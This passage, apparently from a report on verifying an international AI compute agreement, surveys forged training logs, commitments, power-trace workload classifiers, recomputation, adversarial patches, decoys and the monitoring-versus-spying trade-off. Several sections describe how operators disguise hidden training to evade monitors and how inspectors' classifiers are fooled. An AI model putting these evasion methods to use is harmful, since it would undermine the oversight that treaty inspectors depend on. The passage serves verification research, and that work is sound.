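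*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), by Rui Zhang and colleagues, soon refuted that claim with logs that passed the check but took far less computation than real training. Congyu Fang, working with several of the original authors, then found forgeries that took even less computation and worked under many different settings of the check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), their paper, concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

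In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tried to repair the idea. They required the developer to fix the random choices of the training process in advance. They also relied on the fact that a model temporarily fits data it has just seen better than other data. If saved weights show no such effect for the data logged just before them, the log is probably false. Their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but they might miss new ones.

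A treaty also needs a different kind of proof from the one Jia and colleagues had in mind. The owner of a disputed model wants to show that they did *at least* a certain amount of training, while a state under a compute threshold has to show that it did *no more than* the threshold allows. An authentic log of one permitted run doesn't show whether the same chips were used for a second. Baker and colleagues propose combining the logs with a count of all the chips and data on their electricity use, which inspectors would have to do, but they list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open problem.

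Opinions differ on how close the approach is to use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. That is plausible for a cooperative company, but designs for rival states are at an earlier stage. Cankaya presents a system that states could add to existing data centres in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, but calls it a working draft and invites specialists to point out mistakes. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy as of December 2026.

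### Fixing records in advance

Inspectors can at least stop an operator from rewriting its records later. In a *cryptographic commitment*, the operator combines a record $m$ with a random string $s$ and publishes

$$c = H(m, s)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The string $c$ works like a fingerprint. It does not reveal the record, but changing a single digit of the record gives a completely different $c$, and finding another record with the same $c$ is computationally infeasible. When an inspector later asks for the record, the operator hands over $m$ and $s$, and the inspector recalculates $c$.

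The method takes little work even for large archives. The operator can hash a million records in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one string remains. It publishes only that string. To prove later that a particular record was in the archive, it must supply the record and about 20 other hashes. The inspector can choose a sample after the operator has published the string, when it is too late to improve the chosen records. If the operator stores the files, inspectors can also examine them with methods developed later.

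How often an operator must commit matters a great deal. An operator that commits once a month can wait for the electricity bill and write a log to match it. If it has to commit every hour, it must write each part of the invented log before it knows what the inspector will ask for. That makes errors harder to fix, though an operator with a good plan for the whole month may make few of them.

Commitments can also tie a model to its output. The AI company Anthropic has built a prototype called FlashProve with academic and industry partners. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the operator commits to a model's weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and can then prove for each reply that this model produced it. An inspector could use such proofs to test whether supposed customer traffic came from the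 declared model.

The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. A large site therefore could not prove every reply, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent. The prototype covers inference, not training, and even a complete set of proofs would not show that the chips did nothing else or that the customers were real. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) explains that a proof links a reply to a model but does not show that the reply is true.

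Commitments have the same limitation, because an operator can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how a false initial record can undermine later checks. In the experiment, Kimpson trained a monitor on recordings of the electric current a chip draws during permitted work. With honest recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. When a recording left out idle periods, the error was obvious because the monitor then raised the alarm during almost all declared idle time. But if the operator ran training while making the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training afterwards and raise no alarm on declared work. A commitment would have preserved that false recording. To rely on a recording, inspectors would have to control what the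 chip was running when they made it.

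## Checking what declared chips are computing

At a declared data centre, inspectors can check the chips as well as the records. They can measure the chips from outside to infer what kind of computing they are doing, which is called *workload classification*. They can also use *recomputation*, which means repeating a sample of the declared work on another computer to see whether it gives the declared result. Classification needs less access, but a clever operator may evade it, whereas recomputation is much harder to evade as long as inspectors see everything that goes in and out of the chips.

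### Why training looks different from inference

When a model answers a question, data passes forward through it, from the text it receives to the text it produces. Training adds a backward step through the model, which calculates how each weight should change, and then a step that changes the weights. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Training on a text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

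Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the clearest sign of training is the step that changes the model's weights. The chip spends most of that step moving numbers in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less power.

Training also produces different network traffic from serving customers. Chips that train a model together have to share *gradients*, the calculated changes to the weights, while chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis of possible checks, puts the capacity of the cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes a second. It estimates that a rack serving only text could run on 100 kilobytes a second, four million times less.

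Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this difference could be turned into a physical limit. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 10-gigabyte set of gradients would take 28 hours to leave the group, and a thousand such exchanges would take more than three years. Some training methods need far less communication, so the limit would slow training but not prevent it.

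### Ordinary work and disguised work

Rahman and Tajdari tested classification with nine measurements that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to tell training from everything else. Over five rounds, they also devised 20 families of methods for disguising workloads, retraining the classifier after each round.

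Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then tried four ways of disguising workloads. Kimpson used a similar probe for the monitor trained on permitted work.

| Experiment | Ordinary work | Disguises the detector had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 97.6% classified correctly | 92.2% accuracy on average, 43–87% for the hardest group |
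| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detection for three kinds, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of time windows flagged |

The disguises that were hardest to detect in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment came from the last round, when the concealer could study the previous round's classifier. Some escaped that classifier 94 per cent of the time. After being retrained on labelled examples of each disguise, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". But a real inspector would get such examples only by catching the concealer or by inventing the same disguise.

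Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that looks for the dip in power. They added the rule for that disguise, so the higher figure is little evidence of how well the method would detect a new one.

Kimpson's monitor can learn without examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds. However, an alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration, and harmless non-AI programs set off alarms almost continuously. A real operator would also run many more kinds of permitted work than Kimpson's single small model, and inspectors would need recordings of all of them. With a short recording from one day, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days, but recordings from several days largely solved that problem.

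At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that persist or appear on many chips at once, as they should during a large training run.

The source of the measurements matters as much as the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the operator's own software, which could report false readings or replay old ones. Their results therefore hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

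In all three experiments, researchers acted as the party hiding its work, whereas Scher and Thiergart consider a well-resourced government. They think that classifying what its chips are computing from power use and similar measurements would probably be difficult but could be feasible, especially if the government gives inspectors temporary access to its code.

### What a disguise costs

The concealer pays for a disguise in lost computing. Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of 28.1 to 69.3 per cent of training speed across their four kinds. If a disguise wastes a fraction $d$ of the computing, a run that would otherwise take a time $t$ takes

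$$t' = \frac{t}{1-d}.$$

The illustrative 29-day run would take 40 days at the lowest loss and 94 at the highest. To finish in 29 days, the operator would need between 139,000 and 326,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. The delay would also give the inspector up to three times as many readings. But a government that expects a decisive advantage from the model might be willing to wait 94 days. The hardest disguise to detect also restricted how the training could change the model.

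AI-written software could find more efficient ways to disguise a computation than a few researchers can invent. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much more efficient they would be. An inspector could use the same kind of software to find disguises first, but wouldn't know which one the cheater had chosen.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy limits this contest, since an operator can shift energy use around but cannot train without it. This argument is good if the inspector knows how much text the chips actually processed. Otherwise, the operator can invent customers to explain the extra energy, so inspectors have to check the inference itself.

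### Repeating the work

Recomputation would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares which program and model its chips are running.
2. Devices called network taps record what enters and leaves the chips.
3. The operator publishes a commitment to the records and keeps the data.
4. The inspector chooses a random sample of the recorded inputs and outputs.
5. A secure computer runs the declared program on the sampled inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

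Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the taps can record traffic inside a data centre or between it and the outside world. The secure computer is a harder problem. In Cankaya's design, the inspector relies on it to report accurately, and the operator relies on it to reveal nothing else. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

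Suppose a fraction $f$ of the work is forbidden and an inspector randomly samples $n$ pieces of work, with each piece's chance of selection proportional to the computing it uses. If re-running a piece always reveals whether it is forbidden, the chance of catching at least some forbidden work is $1-(1-f)^n$, the same formula as for insiders who might expose a project.

If 1 per cent of the work is forbidden, an inspector who checks 300 samples has a probability of $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent, of catching it. That probability is almost the same for a billion replies as for a million. If a re-run exposed forbidden work only half the time, the inspector would need about 600 samples for the same chance.

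Using more chips to finish a hidden run sooner makes the operator easier to catch. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the illustrative run would take about eight years on 1 per cent of the chips. On 20 per cent, it would take less than five months, but inspectors who took 14 samples would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator.

Results from honest operators do not always match exactly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification, explains that chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Occasionally this changes a word in the reply. Inspectors therefore need to allow some mismatches, or honest operators will fail, but if they allow many, an operator could pass off hidden data as numerical noise.

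*DiFR* (2025) and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) narrow this margin by accounting for how models choose words. A model usually picks each word partly at random. If the re-run uses the same random numbers, it should nearly always pick the same word, and software can calculate how unlikely any different word is.

The second of these papers is about preventing thieves from smuggling out a model's weights, but the same check applies to a treaty. In a test on one model, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity available for hidden information, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If that rate applied to each of 300 samples, an honest operator would have a 3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors should therefore take more samples after a single mismatch before making an accusation.

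Sampling has a bigger gap, because it covers only recorded traffic and misses chips that train without sending anything out. Inspectors therefore also have to show that the declared work keeps the chips busy. They can re-run some requests, measure how much computing or memory each one needs, and compare the total with the site's capacity. If the declared work accounts for 95 per cent of a 100,000-chip site, the remaining 5,000 H100-equivalents would take 580 days to complete the illustrative run. Kimpson reports that power measurements set a much tighter limit on hidden computing once the inspector can re-run the declared work.

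### Why a cleverer concealer gains less

Better AI might help a cheating operator fool classification by making one kind of work look like another. It is less useful against recomputation, because the operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose. AI can help the operator write a more convincing explanation, but it cannot make the declared program produce a different answer. Recomputation is therefore one of the tasks that most favour the inspector, given physical access and complete traffic records.

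The concealer could attack the equipment instead, for example by finding a flaw in a tap or in the secure computer. AI makes this a serious concern. According to the workshop summary, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. AI may also help inspectors prove mathematically that the equipment's software has no such flaws, but they would have to do this before the concealer finds one.

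### What Amodo and Lucid have built

The company Amodo Design hosts H200 chips fitted with current probes. Gargiulo and Kulp made their recordings there, as did Kimpson. Each experiment measured one chip, while a run above the illustrative threshold would need thousands. Kimpson's probe also did not measure the power that the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board, and it could not detect communication between chips.

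Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more complete system for two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. Lucid's devices are meant to confirm the servers' identity and location, sign the power readings, watch the network and compare all this with a signed description of each job. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed.

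Lucid's published figures are targets, not test results. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000, enough to finish the illustrative run in 290 days. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also has a single cabinet for testing power, network and physical checks, but considers it unsuitable for measuring workloads across a cluster.

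Neither company's equipment can monitor chips that lack its instruments, including any at undeclared sites. Even for declared chips, much of the system is missing. In a status report cited by Lucid, Amodo finds significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation, but rates the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as not on track. Amodo also finds that nobody has started testing recomputation systems by attacking them.

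### Inference only, or training as well?

Some researchers want to avoid the hardest part of the problem by allowing monitored chips to run only inference. The AI Futures Project proposes this in Plan A, part of its *AI 2040* scenario. Inspectors would only have to decide whether the chips' output was reproducible as inference, not whether a training run was permitted.

The workshop summary supports starting with proof of which model is running. Participants thought current methods could provide it, and developers already have a commercial reason to want it, because it would reveal tampering by their own staff. The summary leaves proof about training, such as how much computing a run used, to future research.

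*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that checks on inference would probably not be enough. Much of modern training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts is inference, so chips that do only inference may still be contributing to training. According to the analysis, inspectors would need to account for more than 95 per cent of the computing, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or keep hidden information below 0.01 per cent of the output. The 0.5 per cent limit in the weight-theft test is about 50 times too high to meet the last condition.

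When the analysis was first published, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. A later note says developers could build the safeguards at short notice and predicts some prototypes within months. The analysis estimates that any one of the safeguards would probably make training with today's algorithms impractical, and that finding new algorithms would take at least a year. It does not apply that estimate to a period when AI systems can invent training methods quickly. AI could therefore help cheaters even where the sampling is sound, by finding ways to train that need little more than permitted inference.

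An inference-only rule also does not fit Daley's reference case, which permits declared training runs. Inspectors would have to check those runs too, and researchers have already forged the kind of training logs meant for checking them. The two governments could reduce the problem by naming a few declared sites for training, supervising them closely, and limiting the rest to inference.

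## Deceiving the inspectors' own AI

If inspectors use AI to read images, records and power traces, a cheater can try to deceive the AI. The cheater can change how an object looks to the AI, set up decoys, put false data into the AI's training set or the data it analyzes, or trigger more plausible alarms than analysts can check. There is no AI treaty yet, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratories and from the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

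### Patterns that hide a car

An image classifier learns which arrangements of pixels tend to go with an object. Someone who knows how the classifier works can compute a pattern, called an *adversarial patch*, that makes it miss an object any person would recognise.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained a detector from 2018 to find cars from above. They used their full knowledge of the detector to compute patches, which they pasted into aerial photographs. A patch on the car's roof cut the detector's average precision, which reflects both how many cars it finds and how many of its detections are right, from 56 to 6 per cent. Strips around the car cut it to 7 per cent.

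Random patterns on the roof lowered average precision to 20 per cent, a drop nearly three-quarters as large as the computed patch's. The computed patch had a clearer advantage in reducing the detector's confidence that a car was there, cutting it by 73 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for a random pattern.

The outdoor figures are older. Woo and Lee credit them to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which reported one of the first such tests. It used three cars with printed patches, filmed from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Roof patches lowered the detector's confidence by 25 to 80 per cent. Strips around the car lowered it by 86 per cent when tested on a computer but by only 25 and 57 per cent outdoors, perhaps because of small errors in placement and changes in viewing angle.

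Neither test provides much evidence about satellites. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, so it would fill only about four pixels at the 50-centimetre resolution that analysts need to recognise a data centre. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also finds that camouflage can lose its effect with distance, as the fine detail disappears. A data centre's roof is big enough for a pattern that a satellite could see, but there appears to be no published test on buildings. Even a perfect pattern would not change the heat given off by the cooling plant.

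Russia has tried something similar on real trucks. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian military vehicles in mid-2026, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to recognise targets. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, thinks the stripes may work because they make a truck look unlike the images used to train the classifier. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the effect. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, citing The Economist, reports that most combat drones still have a remote operator, whom stripes are unlikely to fool.

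### Decoys in Ukraine

A decoy makes a treaty inspector see something that isn't there. It might be an empty hall with cooling units on the roof, built to use up visits that could have gone to a real site.

Both armies in Ukraine use decoys heavily. The steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to Ukrainian forces by August 2023, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. On 26 January 2026 a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at an airfield about 200 kilometres behind the front. Večernji list's *VIDEO Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) reports that the drone's camera showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and that Rubicon admitted it had hit a fake. The camera got close enough to show these flaws only when it was too late to save the drone.

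A close look sometimes exposes a decoy in time. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) describes a Ukrainian drone that flew close enough to a group of apparent Russian T-72 tanks to reveal that they were inflatable. Manufacturers have responded by adding infrared and radar reflectors. Newsbomb's *Φουσκωτά άρματα μάχης και μαχητικά αεροσκάφη από την Κίνα*, relaying The Telegraph, reports that some Chinese-made inflatables now emit the same radio frequencies as the weapons they imitate. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects the problem to get worse for Ukraine.

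It is unclear how well AI handles any of this. In November 2026 Russian troops began placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads, probably to distract drones with machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* finds no reliable data on whether the tactic works. The public record consists of single incidents, often ones that one side chose to publicise, so it can't show how often AI-aided reconnaissance mistakes decoys for targets.

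A decoy data centre would be harder to make convincing than a decoy tank, because it would have to use 10 MW itself to match the heat of a 10 MW site. But a shell with dummy cooling units might be enough if inspectors look only at ordinary images.

### Fabricated images and poisoned training data

The concealer can also falsify the data instead of altering the site. During the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted a satellite image that appeared to show destroyed American radar equipment in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers traced it to a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain that had been altered with AI. A row of cars was in identical positions in both images. The fake still drew millions of views.

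Genuine images from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the American system, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. So an inspector who rejects a fake picture can't conclude that the event it shows never happened. A concealer could circulate a crude fake of its own hidden site so that genuine images released later look fake too.

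A month later, an image that supposedly showed a ruined American base in Kuwait spread on social media. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* exposed it by comparing the layout with genuine images of several bases and by finding SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. A government could use a tool that adds no watermark, so comparing the image with an independent one is more reliable.

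Making such images has become very easy. On 30 July 2026 Google Earth introduced a feature that generated satellite images from typed requests. Matt Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one (*Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Google paused the feature a day later, after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected (Brumfiel, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026).

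Faked images on social media pose little risk to an inspectorate that receives images directly from its own satellites. The risk is greater when the inspectorate uses public sources for leads, as civilian analysts do, or when one state hands over pictures that accuse another. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same concern about the Biological Weapons Convention, where a state could fabricate health data to hide an outbreak or falsely accuse a rival.

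False data does more lasting damage if it is used to train a classifier, because the classifier may then repeat the error on every later case. No one appears to have documented a government doing this to an inspectorate. The closest measured example is the false initial recording in Kimpson's experiment. Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting their own training examples, but for data centres in a closed country they may have to use whatever the host provides.

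### Flooding the analysts

A cheater who cannot make one false signal convincing can try to send more signals than inspectors have time to check. DiEuliis and colleagues argue that deliberate false alarms would consume responders' time and resources, but they do not measure the effect.

The nearest real case comes from air defence. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* relays a CNN interview in which a Ukrainian commander says his forces have sent hundreds of decoy drones, some empty and some armed, to make Russian crews use up interceptor missiles. Some have jet engines and look like missiles on radar. The account is second-hand, gives no success rate, and comes from the side that benefits from it. An inspector also has more time than an air-defence crew, which may have only minutes to decide whether a target is real.

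But inspectors can run out of political support as well as money. Any large search already produces many false alarms from innocent buildings. If a government creates 50 more, and inspectors find only furniture in ten warehouses, the government has a good excuse to refuse the eleventh visit.

### Who runs out first

Suppose a decoy costs 1 unit, a check costs 5, and each side can spend 100. The concealer can put up 100 decoys around one real site, and the inspector can check only 20 of the 101 sites. If the inspector chooses at random, it has about a 20 per cent chance of visiting the real one.

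Now let software screen every site first, at a cost of $a$ each, and correctly dismiss a share $s$ of the decoys. If a full check costs $k$, the inspector's average cost per decoy is

$$a+(1-s)k.$$

With $a=0.1$, $s=0.9$ and $k=5$, that is 0.6 units, less than the decoy cost to build. The inspector spends about 10 units on screening all 101 sites and 55 on visiting the remaining ten decoys and the real site, which leaves 35. The inspector's chance of finding the real site is now the chance that the software keeps that site on the list.

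The concealer can respond with better decoys or cheaper ones. The table assumes equal budgets throughout, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of one decoy | Inspector's cost per decoy | Who runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI screening | 1 | 5 | Inspector |
| Software dismisses 90% | 1 | 0.6 | Concealer |
| Better decoys, software dismisses 50% | 2 | 2.6 | Inspector |
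| Better decoys at a higher price | 3 | 2.6 | Concealer |
| Invented documents, software dismisses 90% | 0.01 | 0.6 | Inspector |

Cheap AI screening helps most against physical decoys, because they require steel, cooling units and electricity, which AI does little to make cheaper. Invented documents cost so little to produce that the inspector would have to screen them for less than 0.01 units each and dismiss more than 99.8 per cent of the false ones. The inspector would do better to ignore any tip or invoice that no outside record supports.

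Screening also gives the concealer a reason to make the real site look like a decoy. If the software learns to dismiss halls with shoddy dummy cooling units, the concealer might get a working data centre dismissed by adding a few such dummies to it.

### Who moves last

Humphreys expects any paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but Russia could then change the paint and Ukraine would have to retrain it again. RFE/RL has already seen a truck with swirls instead of stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, admits that the Russians are adapting but claims that Ukraine adapts faster.

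Whichever of the inspector and the concealer changed something last has the advantage for a while. An army can repaint a truck quickly, but a concealer has to choose a data centre's shape and cooling system before building it. The inspector can retrain its classifier several times during construction and check the site again each time, so it should usually be the last to adapt when the target is a building. The concealer is usually the last to adapt when the target is records or computing jobs, because an operator can rewrite an invoice in seconds and change how a program runs from one day to the next.

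An inspectorate may be too slow to use its advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) observe that nuclear monitoring has improved in steps, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to broader inspection powers. They warn that a promising algorithm may sit unused for years because of validation procedures, bureaucracy, or states' concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

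The last move is also more useful to a concealer who can test it. Suppose one disguise in ten would fool the inspector's classifier. A concealer with a copy of the classifier could test disguises privately, as malware authors test their programs against scanners, and would have a 90 per cent chance of finding one that works in 22 attempts or fewer. Without a copy, it would have to build its first guess untested, with a 90 per cent chance of failing at the inspection.

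A concealer can practise on other classifiers even if the inspector's is secret. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested vehicle camouflage on detectors that had not been used to design it, and the camouflage still lowered their detection scores by at least 47.1 per cent. An inspector's secret classifier would probably be safer if its design and training data differed greatly from those of public ones, but a large state could build many different substitutes to practise on.

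Frequent retraining makes a stolen copy go out of date. It helps less against a disguise that the inspector has never seen.

Using several kinds of sensor probably gives more lasting protection. An operator using a thermal camera might not notice a truck's stripes, as the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express points out in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. If a disguise has an even chance of fooling each of three independent sensors, it has a one in eight chance of fooling all three. The advanced inflatables in Ukraine show that a determined opponent can imitate several signals at once, but each additional signal makes the decoy more expensive.

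### What a treaty system would have to disclose

A national intelligence agency can keep its classifier secret, but a treaty body would find that much harder. In Daley's reference case, the two governments run the technical secretariat jointly, so a cheating government's own officials would help operate the software. A state accused of cheating would also want to know why the software flagged its building, and other governments would hesitate to impose penalties based on an alarm that nobody could examine.

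DiEuliis and colleagues recommend that AI for monitoring biological weapons resist manipulation and give interpretable results so that other countries trust them. These aims conflict, because a cheater can also use an explanation of why a building raised an alarm to work out what to change.

The secretariat could publish its methods and error rates but keep the random choice of sites secret until the last moment. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each version of its classifier and reveal that version after retiring it, so that others could check that nobody had altered the classifier to produce a particular accusation. National agencies could use their own secret classifiers to find leads and pass them to the secretariat. Its inspectors would then visit the site and count the chips, a method that works even if the concealer knows how they do it.

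### When a disguise gives the cheat away

A concealer who uses a decoy or disguise also risks the inspector finding it and asking why it is there. Suppose that one concealer in five uses fake cooling plants, and that one honest operator in 10,000 has something that looks like one. Finding what looks like a fake plant then multiplies the odds of a violation by 2,000, so odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 2 to 1.

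Inspectors could therefore train software to look for the disguise itself. Woo and Lee suggest searching for unusual patterns on vehicles and checking whether an object disappears and reappears between video frames. Inspectors who detect a disguise also know where to look, whereas detecting a decoy shows them only that the state is hiding something, possibly hundreds of kilometres away.

People who comply with a treaty may still have reasons to hide things. Carmakers in Britain paint prototypes in similar stripes to keep competitors from studying them, according to Vesti.bg, and every army has reasons to deceive satellites around its bases. If honest operators also used such disguises one time in 100, the same discovery would raise the odds of a violation only from 1:1,000 to 1:50.

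States can make innocent explanations rarer by agreeing not to use these methods. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification by satellites and other national means. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make a fake cooling plant a violation even if the inspector never found the data centre it was meant to protect.

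## The secrets that better analysis exposes

Inspectors can use better instruments inside a data centre only if the state lets them in. Even a state that keeps the agreement has reason to refuse, because the power readings and job records that prove its compliance may also reveal how its best laboratories work. The more AI can extract from those records, the fewer the state may be willing to share.

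### Monitoring that doubles as spying

Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman applies the argument to new technology. For instance, to check that a rival keeps a banned weapon away from its military bases, inspectors must know where the bases are, and those locations would be targets in a war. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

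According to Vaynman, a technology helps agreements if it lets states see more from outside. A satellite photographs a base whether or not a treaty exists, so using the picture to check compliance creates no new threat.

A technology also helps if it gives both sides *demonstrable control*, meaning that they can limit what it collects and prove that the limit holds. A host can decide where a human inspector goes but can't stop the inspector from looking around and remembering what they see, even if it confiscates their notes. A fixed camera is easier to accept because the two sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

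If a technology makes violations easier to hide, inspectors need more access, and agreements become harder to reach. In 1979 the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained details of American reconnaissance satellites and could now hide more from them. Congressional leaders questioned whether satellites would still be enough to verify SALT II, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. But if a technology helps a state protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, opening a site to inspectors becomes less risky.

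Vaynman assessed four technologies in this way.

| Technology | Main effects | Agreements become |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | More images from outside the country, many of them public | More likely |
| Drones | Close, flexible observation, but the host cannot be sure where a drone has looked | More likely if states use them alone, less likely as part of agreed inspections |
| 3D printing | Weapons are easier to rebuild in secret, but digital files can show what a factory made | Mixed |
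| AI | Faster analysis, but unclear limits on what it reveals, and easier deception | Less likely |

The Open Skies Treaty shows why she doubts that states would accept drones. It allowed reconnaissance flights by piloted aircraft with agreed sensors and observable routes. American critics still complained that Russia was learning about critical infrastructure, and the United States withdrew in November 2020.

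Vaynman's pessimism concerns inspections that need consent. A state needs no consent to analyse images it already has, and AI helps it analyse far more of them. A state deciding whether to admit inspectors used to know roughly what it had to hide. If a rival's software can combine a harmless-looking detail with other sources to expose a secret, the state no longer knows which details are harmless. The rival could try to reassure it by explaining the software, but that would reveal the rival's own capabilities.

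Some of her evidence is dated, since it comes from the image classifiers and forgeries of the late 2010s. Her point about control has probably become stronger, because a more capable system can infer more from the same data. It implies that, in Daley's reference case, AI makes it easier to search satellite images for undeclared sites, which needs nobody's permission, but may make governments less willing to supply data from inside declared sites.

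States sometimes accept deep inspection. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, came first with 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention got 18.82. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. Washington and Beijing might meet that condition in AI, but Wan and colleagues expect access to systems and training data to be much harder to obtain.

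### Daley's feedback loop

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A laboratory might report only its total chip use, but a series of totals could show how often it runs large experiments. Outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, even a narrow report could reveal the schedule of a new model or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips.

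The problems then reinforce each other:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, inspectors are less certain that the state complies.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the original fear.

Better analysis lets inspectors do more with limited data, but it also gives the inspected state more reason to fear what each record could reveal. Daley concludes that a more technically capable monitor can narrow the range of possible agreements.

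His evidence on how critics use doubt comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheater and called any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how difficult cheating would be and the consequences of being caught.

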